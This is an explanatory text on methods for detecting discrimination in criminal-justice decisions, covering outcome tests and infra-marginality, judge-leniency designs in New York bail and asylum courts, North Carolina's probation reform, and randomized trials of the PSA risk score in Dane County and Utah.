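For bail, a researcher would count pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends, among the people judges released. If released Black defendants commit less misconduct than released White defendants, judges may have released Black defendants only when they looked unusually safe. The researcher does not need to know everything the judge saw, so the test seems to avoid the omitted-variable bias that affects comparisons of court records.

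### Why averages mislead

The outcome test uses the average result for everyone released, but only the close cases reveal a judge's standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. In its example, White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, so they find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of White drivers and 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers. The difference suggests a lower bar for searching Black drivers, even though officers applied the same threshold to everyone. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality, because the averages depend heavily on people far from the threshold.

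The same thing can happen with bail. Suppose groups G and H each have 1,000 defendants. In G, 600 have a 10 percent risk of misconduct, 100 a 20 percent risk, 100 a 30 percent risk and 200 a 60 percent risk. In H, the numbers at the same risk levels are 200, 200, 200 and 400. Judges release members of G whose risk is below 40 percent. The table shows the results if judges use the same threshold for H and if they lower it to 25 percent.

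| | G | H, same threshold | H, stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People released | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Released people who commit misconduct | 110 | 120 | 60 |
| Misconduct rate among people released | 13.75% | 20% | 15% |
| Risk of the riskiest people released | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Released members of G commit the least misconduct, so the outcome test points to a stricter standard for G in both cases. But the standards are the same in the first case, and the judges are stricter with H in the second. Only the bottom row is correct in both cases.

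Looking at release rates as well does not always help. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. These figures are consistent with thresholds of 30 percent for the first group and 35 percent for the second, which would be discrimination against the first. If officers can more easily tell guilty from innocent drivers in the second group, the figures are also consistent with thresholds of 30 and 25 percent, which would be discrimination against the second. Simoiu and colleagues consider it quite ordinary for one group to be harder to judge than another. Innocent drivers who expect discrimination, for instance, may look as nervous as guilty ones.

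Their solution was a statistical model that estimates each group's threshold and spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead in real data too. But the results depend on the mathematical form the researchers choose for the spread of risk, and the data alone cannot show which form is right.

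Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, make that criticism and offer a simpler test. They compare both decision rates and outcomes, and infer discrimination only if the two comparisons agree, as when judges grant bail to one group less often and its released members commit less misconduct.

This conclusion is provably correct under one main condition, that the share of people who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises. Suppose judges are no stricter with H than with G. If H is the safer group, more of its members fall below any threshold, so judges release H at least as often as G. If H is the riskier group, its members below any threshold have a higher average risk, so released members of H commit at least as much misconduct. Either way, one of the two comparisons does not indicate discrimination against H.

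The combined test can miss real discrimination. In the last column of the table, judges release members of H half as often as members of G, partly because they apply a stricter threshold to H and partly because H is a riskier population. Released members of H still commit slightly more misconduct, so the test does not detect the discrimination. It would do so only if judges also detained the members of H with a 20 percent risk, because the misconduct rate among released members of H would then be 10 percent, below the rate for G.

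The condition can also fail. Gaebler and Goel describe a lender who approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. The lender approves 50 percent of applicants in one group, who repay 62 percent of their loans, and 38 percent in the other, who repay 67 percent. The combined test wrongly finds discrimination against the second group, because the lender can more easily tell good risks from bad in that group. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. They then used the test on 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

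### Comparing people at the margin

A more direct solution is to study the people whom judges only just decided to release. Court files do not identify them, but their misconduct rate can be estimated by comparing judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants. Of every 100 White defendants, the strict judge releases 70, of whom 14 commit misconduct, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 19 do. The ten extra releases produce five extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 50 percent among defendants at the margin of release.

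Of every 100 Black defendants, the strict judge releases 60, of whom 15 commit misconduct, and the lenient judge releases 70, of whom 18 do. The lenient judge's 10 additional releases add 3 cases of misconduct, so the rate at the margin is 30 percent. The marginal rates show that judges accepted much more risk from White defendants. The lenient judge's average rates, 24 percent for White defendants and 26 percent for Black defendants, would instead suggest slight leniency toward Black defendants.

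Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this approach in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018) and found that judges were biased against Black defendants. The method works only where cases are assigned almost at random and records show which judge decided each one. It also assumes that judges rank defendants in roughly the same order. If the lenient judge releases 15 people whom the strict judge would detain, but detains five whom the strict judge would release, the net difference of ten releases does not correspond to ten marginal people.

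A comparison at the margin also detects only some kinds of discrimination. Arnold and colleagues explain in their later study of New York that it can reveal prejudice and false stereotypes but not the use of accurate group averages. In the earlier example, judges combined each file with an accurate group average. The marginal person in both groups has a risk of about 30 percent, so the comparison shows no bias, although the judges treated identical files from the two groups differently.

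Researchers also disagree about which marginal people to compare. Suppose judges are harsher on people charged with possessing crack rather than powder cocaine, even though the charge does not predict misconduct, and Black defendants face the crack charge more often. Arnold and colleagues count this as racial bias, because judges end up accepting less risk from Black defendants. In 2020, Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy proposed a narrower definition, which compares marginal Black and White defendants who are alike in every other characteristic the judge sees, including the charge. Under their definition, a judge who treats all crack defendants alike is not racially biased. The narrower definition comes closer to testing whether a judge treated someone differently because of race, and the broader one to testing whether the judge's practice harmed one race without improving public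 safety.

### Estimating the whole gap in New York

Arnold and colleagues wanted to measure the difference in release rates between equally risky Black and White defendants, whatever its source. They used 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges handled between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges rotated through day and night shifts in the city's courthouses, and most defendants came before a judge soon after arrest, so defendants, police and lawyers had little chance to choose the judge. Arnold and colleagues compared judges within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month, and found little relationship between a defendant's characteristics and the judge's leniency.

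Judges released 76.7 percent of White defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 after adjusting for court and time. Among those released, 26.6 percent of White defendants and 33.2 percent of Black defendants committed misconduct. A simple outcome test would therefore suggest that judges favored Black defendants.

The first step was to estimate each group's average risk, including the risk of people whom judges detained. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants in each group would be the group's average risk. No judge did, but some released a very high share of defendants. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, separately for each race. Misconduct rose with leniency, as expected if lenient judges release riskier people. They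 then used three methods to extend the trend to a release rate of 100 percent.

| How the trend was extended | Average risk, White | Average risk, Black | Gap in release rates at equal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The second step used these averages to rescale the release rates. For each group, the formulas are:

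release rate among people who would not commit misconduct = release rate × (1 − misconduct rate among those released) / (1 − average risk)

release rate among people who would commit misconduct = release rate × misconduct rate among those released / average risk

In the city's unadjusted figures, judges released 767 of every 1,000 White defendants, of whom 204 committed misconduct and 563 did not. At the estimated average risk of 34.6 percent, 346 of the 1,000 would have committed misconduct if all had been released, and 654 would not. Judges therefore released 563 of the 654 who would not have committed misconduct (86 percent) and 204 of the 346 who would have (59 percent). Of every 1,000 Black defendants, they released 464 of the 564 who would not have committed misconduct (82 percent) and 231 of the 436 who would have (53 percent).

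The last step is to average the two gaps, weighting each by the share of all defendants it describes. With μ for the average risk of Black and White defendants together, the formula is:

gap at equal risk = (1 − μ) × gap among people who would not commit misconduct + μ × gap among people who would

Here μ is 39.3 percent, so the result is 0.607 × 3.8 + 0.393 × 6.0, or about 4.7 points of the raw 7.2-point gap. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues found 4.2 of 6.8 points, or 62 percent. The other 38 percent reflected differences in average risk. Their other two ways of extending the trend gave 79 percent, so they treat 62 percent as the conservative figure. To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more White defendants.

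Controlling for criminal history and the current charge reduced the estimated gap by 0.7 points. Arnold and colleagues had already made the groups comparable in risk, so this reduction measures included-variable bias.

### Why bail, and what the estimate assumes

This method works for bail because the decision has one lawful purpose that researchers can measure, so two people who would both return to court without a new arrest have the same claim to release. It would be harder to apply to the choice between probation and prison, where judges also weigh what punishment a person deserves. New York law was narrower than most and limited judges to considering the risk of a missed court date. Arnold and colleagues found similar gaps whether they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

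The estimated average risks depend on extending the trend correctly. Without that step, the data allow a wide range, because nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. The average risk of White defendants was 20.4 percent if none of those detained would have committed misconduct, and 43.7 percent if all of them would have. The range for Black defendants is 23.1 to 53.6 percent. With the White average at 34.6 percent, the Black average would have to be 51.6 percent for the gap at equal risk to disappear. That 17-point difference in risk is nearly twice the 9 points that Arnold and colleagues estimated. Estimates based only on judges with a 90 percent release rate, without extending the trend, still show a gap at equal risk of 4 to 7 points.

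To compare judges who worked at different times and places, Arnold and colleagues also had to assume that court and time affect all judges' release rates in about the same way. When they relaxed this assumption, the estimated gap stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. This is probably the weakest point in the study. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through release, and not, for example, through the amount of bail they set.

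Arrest data can bias the results in the opposite direction, because heavier policing of Black defendants would inflate their estimated risk and hide some of the unequal treatment. The similar result for missed court dates is reassuring, because they depend less on police discretion.

### What differed from judge to judge

Arnold and colleagues estimated that 87 percent of judges released White defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants. This is an estimate for the 268 judges as a group and does not identify which of them treated people unequally. The gap averaged 4.2 points but varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. It was smaller among newly appointed judges, more lenient judges and judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants. Judges with large gaps in the first half of their cases tended to have large gaps in the second half.

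To find out why the gaps arose, Arnold and colleagues added a model of how judges weigh uncertain information. They estimated that the misconduct rate at the margin of release was 65.1 percent for White defendants and 57.6 percent for Black defendants, so judges accepted more risk from White defendants. Among all released defendants, the average misconduct rate was higher for Black defendants, so New York is a real example of infra-marginality. The difference at the margin was only just statistically significant.

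The model also allows judges to differ in skill. Some judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates, which should not happen if all judges rank defendants in the same order. The 2018 method relied on the assumption that they do. Making the same assumption about the New York data still produced evidence of bias against Black defendants, so the earlier finding may hold even though the assumption was probably wrong.

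Eliminating this bias might not have produced equal treatment. In a simulation where judges released more Black defendants until the risk at the margin was the same for both groups, the gap in release rates between equally risky people went from 4.7 points in favor of White defendants to 4.2 points in favor of Black defendants. The gap reversed because judges had noisier information about Black defendants, which had been narrowing the original gap. A court that aims for the same risk threshold for both groups may thus have to accept different release rates among people who would behave the same way.

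A court could also use these estimates to decide which judges to focus on. In another simulation, adjusting the release rates of the 20 percent of judges with the largest estimated gaps cut the average gap by 36 percent. Raw differences in release rates also identified many of these judges, but eliminating every judge's raw difference would leave a gap of nearly 2 points against White defendants.

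### Separating judges from their cases

Arnold and colleagues could compare judges because they knew afterward what the correct decision would have been. Many decisions can't be checked this way. Immigration judges decide whether asylum applicants have a well-founded fear of persecution, and nobody observes what would have happened to the applicants elsewhere. Critics have instead pointed to differences in how often judges grant asylum. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) found that grant rates for Chinese applicants in Los Angeles ranged from 9 to 81 percent among judges with at least 50 such cases.

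Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, argue that such comparisons confuse differences in how judges decide with differences in the cases they hear. Courts may give some judges more cases of a certain type, such as those involving children, and two judges who served in different years could not have received the same case. They therefore compare each judge only with colleagues who could have heard the same cases.

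The study used 92,218 asylum cases filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts. It compared the judge first assigned to each case with another picked at random from those holding initial hearings that day. A statistical model estimated the chance that each of the two would grant asylum, given facts such as the applicant's nationality, language and year of application. The average difference over a judge's own cases shows whether that judge is more or less generous than colleagues.

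An average can hide differences that cancel out. If a judge is 20 points more generous than colleagues to half of the applicants and 20 points less generous to the rest, the average difference is zero. Auerbach and Sobel therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction, which gives 20 points in this example.

They also avoided controlling for things the judge may have influenced. They left out legal representation because some applicants hired a lawyer after learning who their judge was. They excluded people who applied for asylum only once they were already in deportation proceedings, since the judge assigned may have affected that decision. When a case moved to another judge, they attributed the result to the first one, because reassignments might not be random.

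In New York, where applicants won 55.8 percent of cases, a judge's grant rate differed from a colleague's by an average of 21 percentage points. In Los Angeles, where applicants won 8.8 percent, the average difference was 5.8 points. Seven of the 20 busiest New York judges had grant rates at least 22 points above or below the court's average, and adjusting for the cases they heard brought only one of them clearly closer to colleagues. Auerbach and Sobel conclude that a few outliers account for the large disparities in New York and that earlier criticism of the immigration courts as a whole was exaggerated.

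Disparity in judges' grant rates is different from disagreement about individual applicants. Two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree about every applicant or about none. Since only one judge decides each case, researchers cannot observe agreement directly. Auerbach and Sobel estimate that two eligible judges would reach the same result in about 78 percent of cases, if the evidence missing from the records matters as much as the facts in them. With no assumption about the missing evidence, the figure could be from 63 to 88 percent.

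A 21-point difference in the court that hears a third of the cases is large for an applicant who cannot choose the judge. About 60 percent of the applications ended without a grant or a denial, often because the applicant withdrew or the court closed the case. The study counts all of these as "not granted", so judges may look more alike than they are when they rule on the merits. Judges also agree more easily in a court that almost never grants asylum.

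Comparing judges with their colleagues also cannot detect a bias that all the judges share, as Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge. If every bail judge in New York had released White defendants 4 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants, each judge would have matched the others. The method is still useful for sentencing, where no later event shows which sentence was right, but it can only identify unusual judges. Determining whether the usual practice is fair would require a separate comparison.

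### Changing the rules in North Carolina

Differences in decisions come from rules as well as judges. A change in the law can show how much the rules contribute, because people who behave the same way face different consequences before and after it. In *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, Rose (2021) studied such a change in North Carolina's probation system. Judges there could revoke probation for any technical violation until the law changed. For violations from December 1, 2011 onward, they could generally revoke it only for a new crime or for absconding (fleeing supervision).

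Among people who began supervised probation between 2006 and 2010, officers cited 62 percent for at least one violation and about half for not paying fees or fines. Standard charges included a monthly supervision fee of $30 to $50 and about $150 in court fees.

Rose compared people who began supervised probation before and after the reform, counting technical revocations and arrests in their first year. Crime might have changed over those years for other reasons, so he also tracked people on unsupervised probation. The reform hardly affected this group, because they had no probation officer and courts had revoked the probation of fewer than 1 percent of them in the first year even under the old rules. The estimated effect is the change among supervised people minus the change among unsupervised people. This design, called difference-in-differences, requires that the two groups would otherwise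 have followed similar trends. Their arrest rates had moved together for more than three years before the reform.

| First year of supervised probation | Everyone | Black | Not Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical revocation, before the reform | 14.9% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Effect of the reform on technical revocations | −5.3 points | −7.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Arrest, before the reform | 28.7% | 31.5% | 26.5% |
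| Effect of the reform on arrests | +2.0 points | +2.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Share of people spared revocation who were arrested | 37% | 31% | 56% |

The racial gap in technical revocations shrank from about 5 points to less than 1, while the gap in arrests hardly changed. Per 1,000 people on probation, the reform prevented revocation for 38 more Black people than others, but the increase in arrests was only about three larger among Black people.

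The last row of the table is the rise in arrests divided by the fall in revocations. For everyone, that is 1.96 / 5.32, or 37 percent. It estimates what share of the people whom courts would have revoked under the old rules were arrested under the new ones. Police arrested 28.7 percent of all supervised people in the first year before the reform, so a technical violation was only a modest sign of higher risk. For people who were not Black, it was a strong sign, since 56 percent is about twice their average arrest rate. For Black people, the 31 percent was no higher than average, so revocation under the old rules did no better than picking people at random.

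Among people who would not have been arrested, the old rules led courts to revoke the probation of 9.1 percent of Black people and 2.5 percent of non-Black people. Among those who would have been arrested, the rules led to revocation for only about 7 percent of either group.

These figures allow a decomposition like the one for groups A and B. Leaving aside people who would still lose their probation after the reform, 8.2 percent of Black people and 3.9 percent of others lost their probation because of the old rules. If Black people had faced the same revocation rates as others at each level of risk, 4.2 percent would have lost their probation. Differences in risk therefore explain about 0.3 points of the 4.3-point gap. Almost all of the rest comes from revoking the probation of Black people who would not have been arrested.

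### Testing the North Carolina result

Rose's calculation assumes that the reform raised arrests only by keeping people in the community. If lighter punishment had encouraged more crime, he would have overestimated the risk of the people spared. He checked arrests that happened before any rule violation, which revocation could not have prevented, and found no increase. Violations for drug use and unpaid fees did not rise noticeably either. He notes that these results fit several randomized trials in which stricter supervision did not change how people on probation behaved.

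Under the reform, judges could still confine rule-breakers for a short period, up to 90 days for people with misdemeanors and 90 days for those with felonies. The estimates therefore compare revocation with a milder punishment. For people with felony convictions, the reform still cut confinement for technical violations by an average of about 200 days for each person spared revocation. North Carolina ended the short confinement for misdemeanors in 2015, and Rose found the same racial pattern among people on probation in 2016.

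If police watched Black people on probation more closely, the 31 percent figure overstates how many of those spared revocation committed crimes, and the true difference between the groups is even larger. A similar reform in Kansas makes it less likely that the result is specific to North Carolina. In 2000 Kansas ended supervision after prison for some people, and Sakoda (2019) found that this eliminated the racial gap in returns to prison without increasing new felony convictions that led to prison.

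Whether the old rules were worth their cost depends on the value of preventing an arrest. Rose estimates that for every $100 North Carolina spent on confining rule-breakers, it saved about $35 that it would have spent on confinement after new arrests. Preventing an average arrest would have to be worth about $43,000 to society to justify the remaining cost. The figure is higher for Black people (about $48,000) than for others (about $21,000) because courts revoked the probation of more Black people for each arrest prevented. Estimates of the cost of crime are too uncertain to show whether the benefits justified the spending.

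Unequal enforcement by officers or judges does not seem to have caused the gap in revocations. For the same type of violation, officers recommended revocation equally often for Black people and others, and judges agreed equally often. Black and White officers showed no consistent difference in how they cited Black people. The gap was as large for failed drug tests, which a computer system schedules, as for missed appointments, which an officer could overlook. Rose acknowledges that these checks could have missed a bias shared by all officers.

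The rules had unequal effects, much like the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, and fees were the clearest example. After the reform, 36 percent of Black people on probation who were not arrested had a violation for unpaid fees or fines, compared with 13 percent of those who were arrested. Part of this difference may arise because people arrested early had less time to fall behind on payments. Rose therefore also used a model that accounts for the timing of violations and arrests, and still found that payment rules were poor at identifying people who would reoffend. He suggests that Black people on probation may have had less access to money or informal loans. According to the model, if courts stopped revoking probation over unpaid fees, revocation would identify future reoffenders better and the racial gap would shrink. Violations of rules about drug use and reporting to an officer were better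 signals of risk.

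## Experiments that give or withhold a risk score

North Carolina changed its probation rules for everyone at once, so Rose had to argue that people on unsupervised probation showed what would have happened without the change. A controlled experiment doesn't need that argument, because researchers randomly choose when an official sees a risk score and compare the decisions. The cases are otherwise similar, so differences in the decisions can be attributed to the score and how officials read it.

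In a vignette experiment, participants read a case in which only the detail under study varies between participants. In a field trial, judges decide real cases, which are randomly assigned to come with or without a score so that the two groups are alike on average. Researchers have more control in a vignette experiment, but a field trial lets them observe what officials do when a decision has consequences.

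### Written cases

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, had judges read a sentencing vignette about either a relatively poor or a relatively well-off defendant, and gave risk information to only some of the judges in each group. The information made judges less likely to incarcerate the well-off defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

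A validation study could not have detected this, because it tests scores, not the people who read them. Averaging over all the judges could also have hidden it, because the two changes go in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that poverty helps a defendant when the judge considers blame but hurts when the judge considers future crime, and that a risk score shifts attention toward future crime. The sentences alone cannot show whether the judges reasoned this way.

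In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked lay people, recruited online, to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and showed some of them a risk tool's estimate. People who saw the estimate predicted less accurately than the tool did alone, and they judged the tool's accuracy poorly. Seeing the estimate led to higher predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower ones for White defendants.

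This is good evidence that people can interpret the same score differently depending on whom it describes, but weaker evidence about courts. Lay participants have no training, don't hear from lawyers and don't send anyone to jail. They were also making predictions, whereas a judge has to decide what to do about a prediction.

Experiments with written cases also leave out some of the discretion involved in producing a real score. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) describes research in which staff who filled in risk forms played down risk factors for minority defendants accused of low-level offenses, and read the facts more harshly for people accused of sexual or violent ones. In such an office, the judge sees a score that staff have already adjusted. This is less of a concern with the PSA, which uses only age, the current charge and past record.

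Risk labels are another source of discretion. Green reports that no prominent tool showed judges a probability, and that the highest risk category in some tools corresponded to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8 percent. Officials often did not know what rates the categories stood for. At that rate, a judge who took "high risk" to mean an even chance of a new arrest would overestimate the risk about thirteenfold, even if the tool was perfectly calibrated.

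### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA on real bail decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first known randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges in criminal cases. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

The county adopted the PSA in 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, an administrator calculated scores for all cases but shared the report only when the case number was even. In those cases, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and a recommendation from a grid that combined them with local policy. Researchers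 followed the cases for two years.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports final results showing that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the report, and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19 to 30 percent.

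The changes in decisions had no detectable effect on the other outcomes measured. Police made a new arrest in 28 percent of cases with the report and 27 percent of cases without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Part of the reason is that the report changed who had to post cash more than how many people did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in a journal in September 2025, analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests, with one judge deciding every case. The judge required cash in 25.2 percent of cases without the report and 25.6 percent with it. With the report, the judge's use of cash bail rose from 43 to 52 percent when the grid recommended cash and fell from 15 to 11 percent when it recommended a signature bond.

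Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two further explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, since people with quite different scores for missing court missed it at similar rates. Cash bail may also have deterred little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, moving 13 percent of a group from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent misconduct by less than 1 percent of the group (0.13 × 0.05).

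### Measuring accuracy with missing outcomes

A randomized trial can show whether a score makes decisions more accurate, even though nobody knows how people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would cause no trouble on a signature bond. This number is about the same in both halves of the trial because defendants are assigned at random. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people and requires cash from 140. With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 575 and requires cash from 125, so the score has prevented 15 unnecessary demands for cash per 1,000 defendants.

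The researcher does not need to know that the true number is 700. If it were 750, the unnecessary demands would number 190 and 175, and the difference would still be 15. In symbols, where each term is a share of all cases:

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds that went well)

The other kind of mistake, a signature bond followed by misconduct, appears in the records. If such cases rose from 190 to 200 in this example, the score would have prevented a net 5 mistakes per 1,000. An analyst who considers one kind of mistake worse than the other can weight them differently.

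*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. It also found no significant change among White defendants, non-White defendants, men or women when each group was analyzed separately. The team's first analysis of the trial had also found little overall effect on decisions, with some suggestive differences by sex.

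These results rule out large effects better than small ones. About a quarter of the defendants were arrested again, and with about 950 cases in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of 4 percentage points in that rate. A change in a racial gap is harder to detect because it involves four groups of cases instead of two. The score could have widened or narrowed the racial gap in cash bail by nearly 8 points without producing a statistically significant result. Only 5 percent of defendants, or about 95 people, had a violent arrest, so the trial provides little evidence about that outcome, which matters most to many judges.

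The method also assumes that the score affected defendants' conduct only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Dane County's commissioners could also impose monitoring or drug testing, and the grid included advice on supervision. If the report changed those conditions and the conditions changed behavior, the estimates would be somewhat inaccurate.

### What if the court had simply followed the tool?

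No defendant in the trial had bail set by the grid alone, but the data still put bounds on how well that could have worked. In 284 of the 943 cases the judge decided without the report, the decision differed from the grid's recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the grid recommended cash, so the records show what the defendants did. In the other 89, the judge required cash where the grid recommended a signature bond, so what the defendants would have done on a signature bond is unknown.

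If 5 percent of the 195 had a violent arrest, the same rate as in the whole sample, the judge was wrong about 10 of them and the grid was wrong about 185. Even under the assumption most favorable to the grid, that none of the 89 would have had a violent arrest, the judge was wrong about all 89 and made 99 mistakes in total, still far fewer than the grid. The comparison is closer for more common outcomes. If a quarter of the 195 had a new arrest of any kind, the grid would make about 146 mistakes and the judge up to 138.

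The study's bounds follow the same logic but allow for chance. Following the grid would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-White defendants. For violent arrests, the judge did better than the grid alone as long as an unnecessary demand for cash counted at least 0.35 times as much as a signature bond followed by a violent arrest. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those values, it was unclear which was better, and the grid alone was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

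This finding reflects the county's grid as much as the PSA's estimates. The grid recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants. If the county had reserved cash bail for the highest scores, the same tool would have led to fewer unnecessary demands for it. The judge's overrides prevented some of the harm that the county's threshold would have caused.

The researchers also gave the PSA's factors to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge in every group they examined. They tested one model with one set of instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

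### The same tool in Utah

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there set bail online without a hearing, using the charges, the arresting officer's short sworn statement and any criminal records they choose to look up. The researchers assigned defendants at random, so that judges saw the PSA report for about half of them.

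| | Dane County, no report | Dane County, report | Utah, no report | Utah, report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid recommended release without cash | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge did not release without cash | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| The same, when the grid recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| The same, when the grid recommended otherwise | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

The two grids recommended release without cash about equally often, but the Utah judges were much harsher than the Dane County judge. The report lowered the Utah judges' use of cash bail by about 5 points overall, nearly all of it among people for whom the grid recommended release. Even with the report, they demanded cash or ordered detention for 72 percent of those people. In Dane County, the report increased the use of cash bail for some people and reduced it for others, so the total stayed the same. A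 single trial of the PSA therefore cannot show its effect on confinement elsewhere, because that effect depends on what judges were doing before.

The published rates imply that about 16 percent of Utah defendants were arrested again within two years when the judge had no report, and about 17 percent when the judge had one. With nearly 5,000 people in each group, chance could easily explain that difference. Judges released more people without cash when they had the report, with no clear rise in crime, although the figures do not rule out a small one. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read, so it is weaker evidence about defendants with a history in several states.

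Whether the Utah judges decided better with the report depends on what cash bail does and how much harm it causes. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would have no new arrest whatever the judge did, those who would have one regardless, those who would have one only if released without cash bail, and those who would have one only if the judge required it (for example, because they lost a job while in jail). An ordinary risk score estimates what people would do if released, so it cannot distinguish someone whom cash bail would prevent from being arrested again from someone it would not affect.

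Nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so the researchers cannot sort individuals into the four types. They can still compare the average value of decisions made with and without the report if they assign a separate loss to each outcome and add the losses up. Because the report was randomly assigned to cases, they can make this comparison without knowing why a judge chose release or cash bail. To estimate the value of decisions made with or without the report separately, or to find the best possible rule, they must also assume that their records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the judges worked only from files, which the researchers obtained.

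Whether the report improves decisions depends on how the analyst weighs different harms. The more harm the analyst attributes to cash bail itself, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions made with the report are better. Counting extra harm when a judge demands cash from people who would have had no new arrest favors the report further, but the advantage shrinks when the analyst also counts a large harm for releasing people whom cash bail would have kept from a new arrest. Imai and colleagues present these results as an illustration of the method. The main results cover all defendants together, so they do not show whether the report changed the racial gap in Utah.

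### When seeing scores changes the judge

Both trials showed judges scores in about half of their cases. That design assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect a judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is unrealistic. A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore scores that are available in only half of cases. A judge may also work out the tool's logic and apply it to cases without a score, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

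Raji and Liu model the judge's response as the share of disagreements in which the judge gives way to the tool. In the simplest version, that share grows with exposure:

share of disagreements where the judge follows the tool = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

Here b is how often the judge would follow the tool with no previous exposure, and a is how much exposure adds. Suppose always following the tool would raise a court's use of cash bail by 20 percentage points, b is 20 percent and a is 40 percent. In a trial that shows the judge scores in half of the cases, the judge follows the tool 40 percent of the time, and the trial measures an effect of 0.40 × 20, or 8 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, the judge follows it 60 percent of the time and the effect is 12 points, so the trial understated the effect by a third.

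A trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. A court has limited time and jail space, and a judge who sees too many high-risk labels may start to ignore them. Suppose that the tool labels half of all defendants high risk, and that the judge follows it 60 percent of the time at first, with that rate falling 3 percentage points for every 10 percent of past cases that showed a high-risk label. In the trial, the judge sees the label in a quarter of cases and follows the tool 52.5 percent of the time, for an effect of 10.5 points. Under full adoption, the judge sees it in half of cases and follows the tool 45 percent of the time, for an effect of 9 points.

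Under this second version, the threshold for "high risk" can change how judges respond to every label, as well as who receives each label. Officials can move that threshold after a trial ends. Green describes how, after police in New Jersey rearrested several people released on gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the state to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. A trial of the original recommendations would not have measured the effect of the new ones.

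Judges may also lose trust in a tool when they see it make mistakes. Raji and Liu note that their model of this effect does not fit bail exactly, because detention hides some outcomes. A judge may hear about a released defendant's new arrest but will never learn that a detained defendant would not have been arrested again. The mistakes judges see would therefore mostly be recommendations to release, so judges could distrust a tool as too lenient even if it was too harsh.

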